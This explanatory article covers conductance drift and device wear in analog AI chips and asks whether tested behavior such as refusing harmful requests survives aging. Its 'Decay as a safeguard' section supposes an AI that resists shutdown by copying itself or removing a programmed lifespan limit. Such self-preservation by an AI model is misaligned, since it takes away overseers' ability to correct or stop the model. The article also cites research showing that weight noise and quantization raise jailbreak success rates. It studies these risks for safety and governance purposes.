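# Drift and degradation of alignment in aging analog AI hardware

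## How analog hardware holds a neural network

Analog AI hardware stores a neural network's weights as physical quantities, usually the conductances of tiny electronic devices, and uses the physics of those devices to do the network's arithmetic. A digital computer stores the same weights as bits, which it can copy exactly. Conductances shift with time, heat and use, so a chip that passed its safety tests when it went into service may be running a slightly different network years later. The alignment concern is that this difference could change behavior the tests had covered, such as refusing to help with a crime.

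There is little direct evidence on how aging analog hardware affects alignment. Device engineers mostly measure accuracy, and alignment researchers mostly perturb models on digital computers. Much of the argument therefore has to apply results from one field to the other.

### The crossbar

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one input counts toward one output. To run a layer, the hardware multiplies every input by its weight and adds up the products, once for each output. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights. These form a matrix, and running the layer means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs. On a digital chip, much of the energy goes into moving weights from memory to the processor. Analog in-memory computing avoids moving them by doing the multiplication inside the memory array.

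The array is a crossbar: a grid of wires with one device at each crossing. The conductance of a device is a measure of how easily it passes current, and it stands for a weight. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, describe the sequence for an IBM-style chip:

1. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to one row.
2. Each device on the row passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance. This is Ohm's law, and it does the multiplying.
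3. The currents from all the devices in a column run into the same wire and add up. This is Kirchhoff's current law, and it does the summing.
4. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of each column turns the total current back into a number.

All the columns work at once, so a single pass does the whole matrix.

In a two-by-two example, the inputs are 2 and 1. At 0.1 volts per unit, the rows carry 0.2 V and 0.1 V. The weights are 1.0 and 0.4 on the first row and 0.5 and 1.6 on the second. At 10 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) per unit of weight, the conductances are 10, 4, 5 and 16 µS. With these scales, the column currents in microamperes (µA) equal the correct outputs, 2.5 and 2.4.

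| State of the array | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 µA | 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.4 µA |
| First device 10% lower | 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 µA | 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.4 µA |
| All four devices 10% lower | 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 2.25 µA | 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 14.4 = 2.16 µA |

A 10% fall in one conductance lowers one output by 8%, from 2.5 to 2.3, and leaves the other at 2.4. If the larger output determines the network's answer, the answer changes. A uniform fall in all the conductances does less harm here because both outputs shrink but keep their order. The effect also depends on the input. With inputs of 0 and 1, the first row carries no voltage, so the faulty device passes no current, and the outputs are 0.5 and 1.6 whether or not the device has changed.

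Real arrays usually need more than one device per weight because a conductance cannot be negative. Designers usually use one set of devices for positive weights and another for negative weights, then subtract the currents, as *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025) describes. Some designs use even more devices per weight. In IBM's *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, 7.1 million weights of a small language model took up 28.3 million devices, about four per weight.

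### Devices that store a weight

A phase-change memory (PCM) cell contains a speck of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Electrical pulses heat the speck and change how much of it is crystalline, which gives a range of conductances in between. IBM's research chips use PCM. PCM's best-known weakness is conductance drift, in which a cell's conductance keeps falling after writing.

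Resistive memory (ReRAM, also RRAM) stores a value in a conducting path through a thin oxide layer. Voltage pulses change the value by thickening or thinning the path. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) lists its problems as variation between devices, drifting resistance, noise and limited endurance (the number of rewrites a device survives).

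A floating-gate cell, the kind used in flash memory, traps electric charge on an insulated conductor inside a transistor. The amount of charge determines how readily the transistor conducts. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Mythic Rolls Out M1000-Series Analog AI Accelerators; Raises $70M Along The Way*, the American company Mythic uses each cell as a variable resistor, and its chips compute with the weight stored in the cell without first reading it out.

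Writing an analog value takes several tries. The chip sends a pulse, reads the conductance, compares it with the target and repeats until the two are close. Engineers call the remaining error programming noise. Because of it, even a new chip runs a network slightly different from the one that was trained. Programming noise stays fixed while the chip runs, whereas read noise and drift vary with time.

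Some hardware sold as "analog in-memory computing" stores weights digitally and computes sums in analog. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), a simulator paper, describes designs that keep each weight as ordinary bits in SRAM, a fast digital memory, and use fixed capacitors to add up charge. Such a chip has no stored conductances that could drift, though its analog circuits may still age.

### What stays digital

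A crossbar suits multiplication by a matrix that rarely changes, such as those in a language model's linear layers, which hold most of the trained weights. It is poorly suited to attention, the step in which the model compares each word with the words before it, because both sides of that multiplication change with every text and the chip would have to keep rewriting its devices. Büchel and colleagues assume a chip that computes attention and the activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps between layers) in 16-bit digital arithmetic and also stores the model's running record of earlier words digitally. In *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*, Spoon, Tsai and colleagues (2021) also computed attention digitally, with numbers as short as six bits.

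Only a small share of the operations stays digital. In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says that matrix multiplication is about 95% of the problem and that the other 5% needs a digital partner. This division matters for aging because most of what a model learned in training, including whatever makes it refuse a request, is stored in the layers that go onto the analog devices.

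### Reference copies and in-place learning

For most analog chips, engineers train the network on digital machines and then write the weights into the devices. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) did this with image-recognition networks in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*. They used hardware-aware training, which exposes the network to simulated hardware errors so that it tolerates real ones, and reported no appreciable loss of accuracy on transfer to PCM. The digital weights remain on file as a reference copy, which engineers can use to check an old chip's weights or rewrite them.

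Researchers disagree about how faithfully an analog chip can reproduce its reference copy of a network. In their review, Ulmann and colleagues argue that a network's weights cannot simply be copied from one analog device to another, and that the network must be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the system that will run it. Büchel and colleagues instead aim for a single round of training general enough to survive the noise of many different chips. Both groups accept that the copy on the chip is approximate. Results on small networks favor Büchel and colleagues' approach more than the review's wording suggests. After hardware-aware fine-tuning, IBM's ALBERT chip scored on average only 1.8% below the digital original on a set of language-understanding tasks.

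In-place learning changes the analog devices themselves as the system learns. One method applies the standard training rule through electrical pulses. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) describes circuits that send random pulses along the rows and columns of a crossbar. The pulse rates are proportional to the inputs on one side and to the output errors on the other. Each device's conductance changes, on average, in proportion to the product of the two rates, as the training rule requires.

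Another method, equilibrium propagation, needs no separate circuit for errors. Ulmann and colleagues explain that the system runs twice on each example. It first settles freely into a state of minimum energy, then settles again while a weak force nudges its outputs toward the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference in squared voltage across its own device between the two runs. This works even with mismatched components because both runs use the same circuit. The method worked only in simulation when Moore covered it some years ago in *Startup and Academics Find Path to Powerful Analog AI*.

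A system that learned in place may never have had a reference copy. An engineer could read out its conductances and save them, but the file would be of limited use on another chip. For example, if one column has a weak amplifier, learning will have raised the conductances in that column to compensate, and the same values would give the wrong output on a chip with a sound amplifier. Geoffrey Hinton named this situation mortal computation. The file would still be useful for the original device, because engineers could compare later readings with it.

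A chip can also combine the two arrangements. Ulmann and colleagues point to continual learning on the device as one way to offset hardware errors. If a chip starts from a reference copy and then adjusts its own weights, they gradually diverge from that copy. Rewriting them from the file would erase the adjustments along with the changes caused by wear.

Training a neural network directly on analog hardware is still mainly a research subject. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, finds that analog arrays are well suited to inference, which means running a trained network with fixed weights. Training is harder because weight updates are more sensitive to numerical error and drift.

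### What a check at deployment establishes

Alignment here means that a system acts as its makers intended, which includes refusing harmful requests. Experiments measure only part of this, such as the percentage of listed harmful requests that a model refuses, and the part measured varies between experiments.

Suppose an engineer sends a newly written chip 1,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from a large collection, and the chip's model refuses every one. By the usual 95% statistical bound, it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of the requests in that collection. This result describes one chip in one physical state, and extending it to other kinds of requests, other chips or later times requires further inference. The model may respond differently to other kinds of requests, a second chip written from the same reference copy has different programming noise, and the first chip's conductances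 will have changed after three years.

With a digital model, the last two inferences need almost no separate evidence, because any server that loads the same file gets the same weights, now or in ten years, apart from rare faults. On analog hardware, each inference needs its own evidence. Even a repeated check can miss a change. In the two-by-two array, for example, a tester who always set the first input to zero would see identical outputs before and after the fault.

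### The hardware of late 2026

Existing analog chips are small by the standards of language models. Mythic says its flash-based M1 holds up to 80 million weights and that customers already have it for uses such as cameras, drones and cars. A model with one billion weights, tiny for a chatbot, would need at least 13 of these chips. The company is targeting 2027 for its next chip, Vanguard, which it intends for large language models. Each analog die will have 30 million compute cells, according to Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up*, so the plan depends on joining many dies together.

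TetraMem, a Californian company, bases its chips on ReRAM. In May 2026 it announced that its MLX200 chip had passed initial tests in silicon and that it aimed to ship evaluation kits in the second half of the year. In October it sent the design of a successor, the MLX300, to the factory. According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), the MLX300 should hold up to 64 million four-bit weights for audio, vision and small language models. Its efficiency figures are also targets. Other ReRAM work is at an earlier stage. Weebit Nano offered its silicon to researchers as an experimental platform in November, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026).

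EnCharge AI's EN100, announced in May 2025, is the exception on size, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with tens of billions of weights. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, found no published shipments, price or language-model benchmark as of November 2026, and treats the product as not yet in volume production. The EN100 also uses capacitors. The company's chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan (2025), in *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, contrasts it with PCM, ReRAM and flash chips and stresses that it is "not weight stationary", meaning that weights are not stored permanently in the computing array. So aging conductances appear not to affect the only announced product here with room for a large language model.

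In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, IBM researchers ran a speech network of 45 million weights on more than 140 million PCM devices across five chips, with some of the auxiliary computing done off the chips. Büchel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that trials of hardware-aware training on recent analog chips had covered only networks with fewer than 50 million weights. They tested their own language models, which had at least one billion weights, only with simulated analog noise.

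## The main views on whether checked behavior survives aging

The main views on whether an aging analog chip stays aligned come from device engineers, ethicists, neural-network theorists and safety researchers, most of whom were working on other questions.

### Drift as lost precision

Groups that build analog hardware, including IBM's, generally treat drift as an error they can measure and reduce. They rarely argue that this view holds for behavior, but they assume it in practice when they judge chips by accuracy.

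Matthew Marinella, a device researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, explained the reasoning in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* in 2021. Neural networks must generalize beyond their training examples, so they must already cope with some error. A digital processor running ResNet50, a standard image classifier, should label 75% of a well-known test set correctly, while an analog processor might reach 74% under ideal conditions. For many applications, that loss is acceptable in return for a chip that is orders of magnitude faster and more efficient.

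The same reasoning applies to an old chip. Drift adds to the errors the chip had from the start, but engineers can offset much of it, for instance by retraining or by adjusting the chip's outputs, which is called drift compensation. If accuracy stays within tolerance, the chip is still, for practical purposes, running the network that passed the tests.

Recent work on language models shows that engineers can correct much of the accuracy loss. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), unmodified models on PCM and ReRAM fell to near-chance accuracy in most settings one day after programming. A correction method that requires no retraining raised average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by 28.1 percentage points. With six- or eight-bit converters, two models with 8 and 14 billion weights came within 4 points of their digital accuracy.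 The gaps were larger for models with one to two billion weights.

Some groups look for networks that tolerate more error. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine many words over several rounds instead of writing one at a time. In tests on a cluster of 16 flash-based chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as conventional ones. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) keeps the main weights on the analog arrays fixed and trains a small set of added weights to compensate for the hardware's errors.

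These results cover short periods. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference* covers one day. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), a simulation of a spacecraft guidance network, found that performance on PCM worsened by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 within 24 hours. Retraining largely compensated for failed devices, but only until about 10% of all devices had failed. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), a roadmap for cameras that use devices such as ReRAM, puts certified use in safety-critical products at 2030 or later. Its target for the average time between failures is more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous use.

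Average accuracy also doesn't show which answers have changed. On 50,000 test images, a fall from 75% to 74% means 500 fewer correct labels. The aged chip might get 500 more images wrong and change nothing else, or it might get 3,000 newly wrong and 2,500 newly right. Similarly, a language model's test score could stay the same even if the model stopped refusing some requests it used to refuse.

### Checks that lapse

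On a stricter view, a test result holds only for the device as it was on the day of the test. Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics of analog AI*, come close to this view of analog hardware. They interpret the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to mean that analog systems must be shown to stay stable as they age. Where the hardware varies too much, they call for more frequent checks and recalibration, and for clear limits on where and how people may use it. They judge digital AI better suited to alignment with specific values because it behaves more reliably.

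Marinella defends analog computing but gives a physical reason for the extra checks. A digital flash cell can leak charge for years without causing an error, because the controller checks only whether the cell is above or below a set level. An analog cell's exact level is the weight, so any leak can affect the result immediately. Many cells also shift at once. Error-correcting codes can repair a wrong bit in digital memory, but it is unclear what would count as a wrong bit in an analog cell.

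*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026), a summary of three studies of neural-network chips that compute in memory, warns that rare combinations of small device variations can cause massive losses of accuracy. Engineers can miss these combinations if they average over random samples of devices.

The argument is that the device's physical state determines what the network computes, that this state changes on its own, and that a small change occasionally has a large effect. An old test is therefore weak evidence of how the device behaves now until someone repeats it.

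None of these authors measured refusals, so any argument about alignment has to rely on research on digital models. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports one such experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding noise to either the weights or the signals passing between layers raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get past the model's refusals. However, the noise was artificial, and real drift may differ in size and pattern.

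Engineers can reply that a changed device does not always need a new test. If a tester has measured how much change a behavior can withstand, and the device has drifted by less than that, the old result still holds. Alignment researchers have a related concept called the safety basin, the region around an aligned model within which random weight changes leave its refusals intact. The disagreement is then about how much change a behavior can withstand, and whether anyone has measured this for refusals as well as accuracy.

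Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain's spiking neurons, and some of these chips keep adjusting their own weights. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) make the stronger claim that audit and certification "become obsolete" for such chips, because regulators assume that an auditor can inspect a fixed set of weights. The weights change because the chip keeps learning, so the problem would arise even if the chip never wore out.

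### Change as part of the design

Other researchers would accept hardware that changes, or even seek it out. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explains that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same weights will run on any copy of a machine. This makes the knowledge in the weights "immortal", because it outlives each machine, but it also requires precise manufacturing and a lot of power.

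Hinton proposes giving up the separation of software from hardware. Manufacturers could then allow large, unknown differences between devices, and a learning procedure would find weights that make good use of each device's quirks. The learned knowledge would be lost when the device fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation and suggests it may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts.

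The proposal needs a learning method that works without a full description of the hardware. Backpropagation, the standard method, requires an exact model of what the network computed. Hinton's alternative runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for the real data and low for the false data. On a standard set of handwritten digits, its error rate was about 1.4%, roughly the same as backpropagation's on comparable networks. The tests used small networks of a few million connections, and Hinton left open whether the method would scale.

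Hinton's account does not discuss wear, but one can reasonably infer that a procedure able to learn around manufacturing differences could also learn around slow changes in the same device. Some engineers want this, and the vision-sensor roadmap includes chips that adapt to aging through their own learning, without external retraining. But learning repairs only what its training signal measures. If that signal rewards correct predictions and does not measure refusals, the device could stay accurate while its refusals weakened.

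The argument is also limited to chips that learn in place, and doesn't cover chips written from a reference copy. Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) notes that no one has yet given a constructive definition of mortal computation, and defines it only as computation that is not immortal. This definition gives little help in classifying a chip that starts from a file and then learns on its own.

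Knowledge can still pass from an old device to a new one through distillation, in which the new device learns to match the old one's outputs. These include the probabilities the old device gave to wrong answers, which show how it generalizes. Hinton describes the transfer as approximate and, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), calls education of this kind "a slow and painful process". In *Hinton* (2023), a LessWrong post, the blogger the gears to ascension suggests copying the weights as closely as possible before distilling. With either method, an approximate match on the examples used for transfer does not guarantee that the new device will refuse everything the old one refused.

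*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) extends Hinton's term to machines modeled on living things, which maintain themselves in a changing environment. The simplest would hold essential variables, such as temperature and stored power, within set limits. More advanced ones would anticipate trouble, and the most advanced would repair and reproduce themselves.

Their mathematics comes from Friston's free energy principle. The system acts to lower a quantity F, where F ≥ −log p(m). Here m stands for the states at the system's boundary (what it senses and does), and p(m) is their probability under the system's own model. Because −log p(m) is large when p(m) is small, a system that keeps F low avoids states that are unusual for it. Fast signaling, slower learning and still slower changes to the physical structure all lower F.

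Such a system maintains its essential variables, its identity as a distinct thing, and its organization, meaning the relations among its parts and processes. The parts themselves may change. This list does not include behavior that people have approved. That omission matters in Ororbia and Friston's own example, the homeostat, an early machine built by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. When a variable left its permitted range, the homeostat switched to new settings until the variable came back. It kept any settings that achieved this, even if they changed its behavior in other ways.

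A designer could try to include refusing harmful requests among the things the system maintains, but Ororbia and Friston's definition doesn't require this. They reject treating AI as a tool, and think such machines might come to care about others and might also break their own rules. Their proposal is also far from current chips. Besides the homeostat, their examples of existing mortal computers include lab-grown tissue, fungi and small machines made of frog cells.

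### Digital systems change too

The first three views assume that digital models are a stable standard for comparison. A fourth view is that they may not be. No named author defends this view in full, and its main support is research on perturbed digital models.

One view is that the fair comparison for an aging analog chip is a digital system in everyday use. The file of weights may be fixed, but the running system also includes a number format, software and a physical processor, and operators change these for cost and speed. In *Aligned but Fragile*, quantization (rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits) raised the attack success rate, as noise did. The effect was worse when both the weights and the signals between layers had only four bits. Transistors also age, which is the subject of *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), and digital processors sometimes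 produce wrong results without any error signal.

Comparing aging to quantization is reasonable, but the two cases differ. An operator decides when to quantize a model, and can test the result once and then copy it exactly. An analog chip keeps changing after its test, and each chip changes in its own way.

### Decay as a safeguard

One suggestion is that a dangerous system cannot last forever if its hardware wears out. No one has clearly defended this idea in print for analog wear. In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, the bioethicist Richard Gibson (2023) considers a related idea, a programmed limit on the life of a human-level AI. He grants that such a limit would be "one further safeguard" against an AI that seized power and never died, but he rejects it because it would wrong a being with the moral standing of a person. The AI might also remove the limit or copy itself before the limit took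 effect.

Kiener and colleagues also see a safety benefit in analog hardware, but their reason is that its weights are hard to copy. An AI that feared being switched off might try to copy itself to other machines, which would be harder with analog weights.

Neither argument shows that wear makes a system safer. A reference copy would let someone restore a worn-out system on a new chip, and a machine that repaired itself might not wear out. Also, if a system's refusals fail before its abilities do, it will be less restrained but still capable for a time.

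### The questions that divide the views

1. How far do stored weights move over years of use, and how do devices fail? An old test result is more likely to hold if the changes are small and predictable.
2. What can correction restore? Engineers have shown large recoveries in accuracy, but recovering the tested behavior may require more.
3. Does safe behavior fail before ability does? If it does, accuracy is a poor warning sign and decay is a poor safeguard.
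4. Does wear produce a broken system, or a capable one with different aims?
5. Would anyone notice the change?
6. How stable are copied digital weights in practice? The answer determines how much additional risk analog aging brings.

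## How stored weights drift, wear out and fail

The weights on an analog chip change in two main ways. Conductances drift, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and devices wear out or fail, sometimes after years of normal service. Engineers have measured drift closely over hours and days, and a few experiments lasted weeks or months, but none of these experiments measured refusals. For longer periods, engineers mostly extrapolate.

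### Why phase-change memory drifts

The chip stores a low conductance in a PCM cell by melting part of the material with a short pulse of current. The melt cools too quickly to crystallize, so it freezes into a glass. The atoms in the glass then slowly settle toward a more stable arrangement, a process called structural relaxation. *Effect of Peierls-like distortions on transport in amorphous phase change devices* links this relaxation to drift, in which the resistance of the glass rises as it ages and the cell's conductance falls.

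Physicists still disagree about how much of the drift this explains. Relaxation depends on heat, so it should slow down in the cold. *Resistance Drift in Ge2Sb2Te5 Phase Change Memory Line Cells at Low Temperatures* (2019) tracked cells from 27 °C down to −148 °C and found that drift continued throughout that range. Light also affected the cells, and the paper concludes that drift is mainly an electronic process. In *Accelerating and Stopping Resistance Drift in Phase Change Memory Cells* (2020), a strong electric field greatly reduced or stopped drift.

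A formula that fits a day of drift data can fail as a ten-year forecast if a different process takes over. This is harder to rule out while researchers disagree about what causes drift.

### The drift law

Engineers describe the fall in conductance with a power law, which Joshi and colleagues used for their PCM chip:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−v)

G(t₀) is the conductance first read at time t₀ after writing, G(t) is the conductance at a later time t, and v is the drift exponent, which varies between devices. Each tenfold increase in the time since writing lowers the conductance by the same proportion. If v is 0.05, the conductance falls by 11% both between one minute and ten minutes and between one year and ten years.

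Under the law, the logarithm of a conductance falls by v × ln(t/t₀), where v is the exponent. The average exponent determines how far conductance falls across the array, and differences between exponents shift the weights relative to one another. If the exponents have a standard deviation of s, devices that started out equal develop a relative spread of about s × ln(t/t₀).

In this illustrative example, all the devices start at the same conductance. Their exponents have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the first reading comes 25 seconds after writing.

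| Time after writing | Mean conductance, as a share of the first reading | Relative spread between devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% | 5% |
| 1 day | 67% | 8% |
| 1 month | 56% | 12% |
| 1 year | 50% | 14% |
| 10 years | 44% | 16% |

Conductance drifts about as much in the first day as in the next ten years. In each period, the mean conductance loses about a third of its value at the start of the period, and the spread grows by about 8 percentage points. A month-old chip is therefore much closer to its ten-year state than a chip on its first afternoon is, so the timing of a safety test matters.

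### The average fall and the spread

A uniform fall in conductance did little harm in the two-by-two array described earlier because the outputs kept their order, but it can be disastrous in a network with many layers if nothing corrects it. Joshi and colleagues wrote a 32-layer image-recognition network onto PCM devices, read the conductances repeatedly for a day, and used the readings to run the network in software. Without correction, accuracy fell within about 1,000 seconds from 93.75% to 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten types of image.

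The devices had an average exponent of about 0.06, so by the drift law their mean conductance had fallen by only about 20% at that point. The damage was so large because it built up from layer to layer. Each layer passed on a weaker signal than the next was trained to receive, until signals no longer propagated through the network.

A single correction factor for each layer kept accuracy above 92.6% for the whole day, so the average fall in conductance, though destructive, is fairly easy to offset. Differences in drift between devices are harder to correct. Suppose one device starts at 10 µS with a drift exponent of 0.06, and another starts at 9 µS with an exponent of 0.04. Their conductances are equal after about 80 minutes, and after a day they are 6.1 and 6.5 µS. Multiplying both by the same factor cannot restore their original order.

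Joshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a detailed model of their chip. In the model, the slow loss of accuracy that remains after correction comes from differences in drift between devices and between stored values, and the short-term fluctuations in accuracy come from read noise.

How much error a network can withstand depends on the task, so one network's tolerance doesn't reliably predict another's. Joshi and colleagues tested their hardware-aware training by simulating the same amount of weight noise in training and in use. When the noise was 5% of a layer's largest weight, accuracy on a ten-class task stayed within half a percentage point of the digital original. On a harder task with 1,000 classes, noise of only 1.2% in every layer lowered accuracy by more than half a point. These percentages are not directly comparable with the spread in the table, which is relative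 to each device's own conductance.

### Exponents in real devices

The example's exponent of 0.05 is slightly lower than the 0.06 that Joshi and colleagues measured. At 0.06, a conductance would fall to about 37% of its first reading after ten years. In the low-temperature experiments, cells in the glassy state had exponents between 0.07 and 0.11. If the law held for ten years, these cells would keep 17% to 32% of their conductance.

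Newer designs drift much less. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, describe an IBM cell with a thin conducting film, or liner, next to the phase-change material. During a reading, current bypasses the drifting glass and flows through the liner. In an array of 64 such devices, the median drift exponent was 0.006. At that rate, a conductance would still be about 91% of its first reading after ten years. The experiment tested the prototype array on multiplication but did not run a neural network. *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift* reports an alloy that would eliminate drift in the phase-change material itself.

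Some of the variation in exponents comes from how much of the material is glassy, and thus from the stored value. In ordinary cells, the exponent rises with the glassy share because glass drifts more than crystal. Boybat, Nandakumar and colleagues found this dependence in the average behavior of 10,000 devices (*Impact of conductance drift on multi-PCM synaptic architectures*). In the cells with liners, the exponent falls as the glassy region grows, because the liner has more influence.

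The rest of the variation looks random. *Phase change memory technology*, a 2010 review, described drift in thin films as fairly predictable but found that short-term drift varied from cell to cell and blurred the stored levels. IBM's simulation software, aihwkit, now models both the pattern and the randomness by drawing each device's drift exponent from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation depend on the stored value, according to its *Inference and PCM statistical model*.

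Two chips with the same network will age differently. *AnalogNAS* (Benmeziane, Lammie and colleagues, 2023), a method for designing networks that suit analog hardware, therefore repeats each accuracy test over many simulated devices. It searches for designs whose accuracy is high after one day, changes little over a month and varies little between trials. In the paper's simulations, one day of drift drastically reduced the accuracy of standard image networks.

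Boybat and colleagues also found that drift can restart. Time in the drift law is counted from the last programming pulse, so a newly rewritten chip goes through its fastest period of drift again.

### What drift does to a chip's results

In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on multiplication. Each of the chip's 64 cores holds a 256-by-256 matrix of weights, with four PCM devices per weight. They wrote random weights to every core, sent in 2,048 random sets of inputs and compared the outputs with exact arithmetic. They separated the error caused by wrong weights from all other error, such as distortion in the converters.

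The error caused by inaccurate weights grew over time, and so did the total error. Rescaling each core's output helped only partly, because the weights drift at slightly different rates. The other errors shrank a little, probably because the weaker currents used a smaller part of the converters' range. Overall, the chip was about as precise as a digital one that stores each weight in three to four bits, or 8 to 16 levels.

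Weight errors can change individual answers while barely changing the average score. Le Gallo and colleagues used the same chip to run a network that writes captions for images. The average score was almost identical to that of the digital original, but some captions were better and others worse. The chip's ordinary errors caused these differences, without years of aging.

For language models, the evidence on long-term drift is more encouraging but less direct. *Impact of Phase-Change Memory Drift on Energy Efficiency and Accuracy* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, an early language model used for tasks such as classifying text. It found that accuracy loss after extended drift can be minimal if the PCM devices have liners and engineers choose carefully how to divide each weight among several devices. Drift also lowers conductance, which reduces current, and in the simulations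 the peak energy efficiency of multiplication rose by 3% to 15% between one day and ten years.

*Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors*, the spacecraft simulation mentioned earlier, gave a less reassuring result, with error still rising after the first day. The simulation measured error as a loss, which is zero when the network's steering commands match the ideal ones. On PCM, the loss was 1.4 to 1.6 times its original value after 24 hours and twice its original value after 48. On ReRAM, it was about 1.3 times its original value after 24 hours and 1.5 times after 48.

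Under the drift law with an exponent of 0.05, the mean conductance of PCM falls by only another 3.4% between 24 and 48 hours, yet the simulated loss rose noticeably. This result comes from one small network with simulated devices, and part of the increase may be chance. Still, it suggests that a network's performance need not level off just because drift slows down. The paper treats drift as a lesser problem than noise. Even its best analog network, with no drift or faults, had a loss about ten times that of the digital version.

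### ReRAM

ReRAM changes differently. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, studied an IBM array of 32 ReRAM devices. They wrote each conductance to within 0.2% of its target. The standard deviation was less than 0.1 µS immediately after writing and about 0.6 µS ten minutes later. They cite earlier work that attributes such changes to random motion of defects in the oxide layer.

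After an hour, the ReRAM devices' conductances had fallen by an average of 0.7 µS, although some had risen. The shift was roughly the same size whatever the stored value, whereas PCM loses a percentage of its conductance. Small conductances therefore changed more in proportion, since 0.7 µS is 7% of 10 µS but less than 1% of 90 µS.

Falcone and colleagues then followed devices at a single conductance, 50 µS, for one week at room temperature. They plotted the average and the spread against the logarithm of time, fitted straight lines and extended them to ten years. They used these projections to simulate multiplication on a larger array. The typical error rose from 0.06 one second after writing to 0.2 after ten years.

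On a logarithmic scale that starts at one second, a week covers about two-thirds of the distance to ten years, even though it is only 0.2% of the time. This makes the extrapolation more reasonable than it first appears, provided that no new process begins after the first week. Heat could start such a process. An earlier test of similar devices found less than 4% drift at 85 °C, which is reassuring, but the test lasted only 72 hours.

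Results from one type of ReRAM may not apply to another. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a statistical model of long-term ReRAM drift from IBM's software. In this model, the average shift after t seconds is 0.089 × log(t) µS, and the standard deviation is 0.4118 + 0.042 × log(t) µS. After one second, the average has not moved, but the standard deviation is already 0.41 µS. The average then rises slowly, whereas it fell in the array that Falcone and colleagues tested.

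### Two months of electrochemical cells

The longest direct measurement among these studies was on a third type of device. In *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance*, Gross, Oh and colleagues (2025) built cells that store a value by moving oxygen vacancies (gaps left by missing oxygen atoms) into or out of a thin film. They wrote values to 100 cells and left them in ordinary room conditions for two months. Conductance fell by 0.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6%, much of which came from the limited precision of the measuring circuits.

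Gross and colleagues also tested single cells at high temperatures to estimate how long they would last. Heat speeds up many physical processes, so an hour at high temperature can simulate years of normal use. The conversion depends on the activation energy, which measures how strongly temperature affects the speed of a process. The cells showed no loss in about two hours at 85 °C, but small losses appeared within about an hour at 215 to 245 °C. From these results, the team calculated an activation energy of 1.59 ± 0.35 electronvolts and suggested that the cells could hold their values for ten years at 85 °C.

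The result is very sensitive to that uncertainty. With an activation energy of 1.59 electronvolts, one hour at 230 °C would be equivalent to about 320 years at 85 °C. With 1.24 electronvolts, the low end of the range, the same hour would be equivalent to only about 12 years.

The two-month test also revealed a weakness in the heated tests. Based on those tests, the cells should have lost nothing measurable in that time, but they lost a little. Gross and colleagues suggest that the cause was either long-term drift or oxygen leaking in from the air, which better sealing might prevent. Heating a device speeds up the processes that respond strongly to heat, so heated tests can miss a slower process that does not.

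### Temperature in use

Warming also raises the conductance of PCM glass directly, without any aging. Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy for this effect of 0.29 electronvolts in the glass and 0.10 in the liner. By the standard formula, warming from 25 to 45 °C would roughly double the glass's conductance but raise the liner's by only 28%. In tests of 27 complete devices, the average was close to the liner's value.

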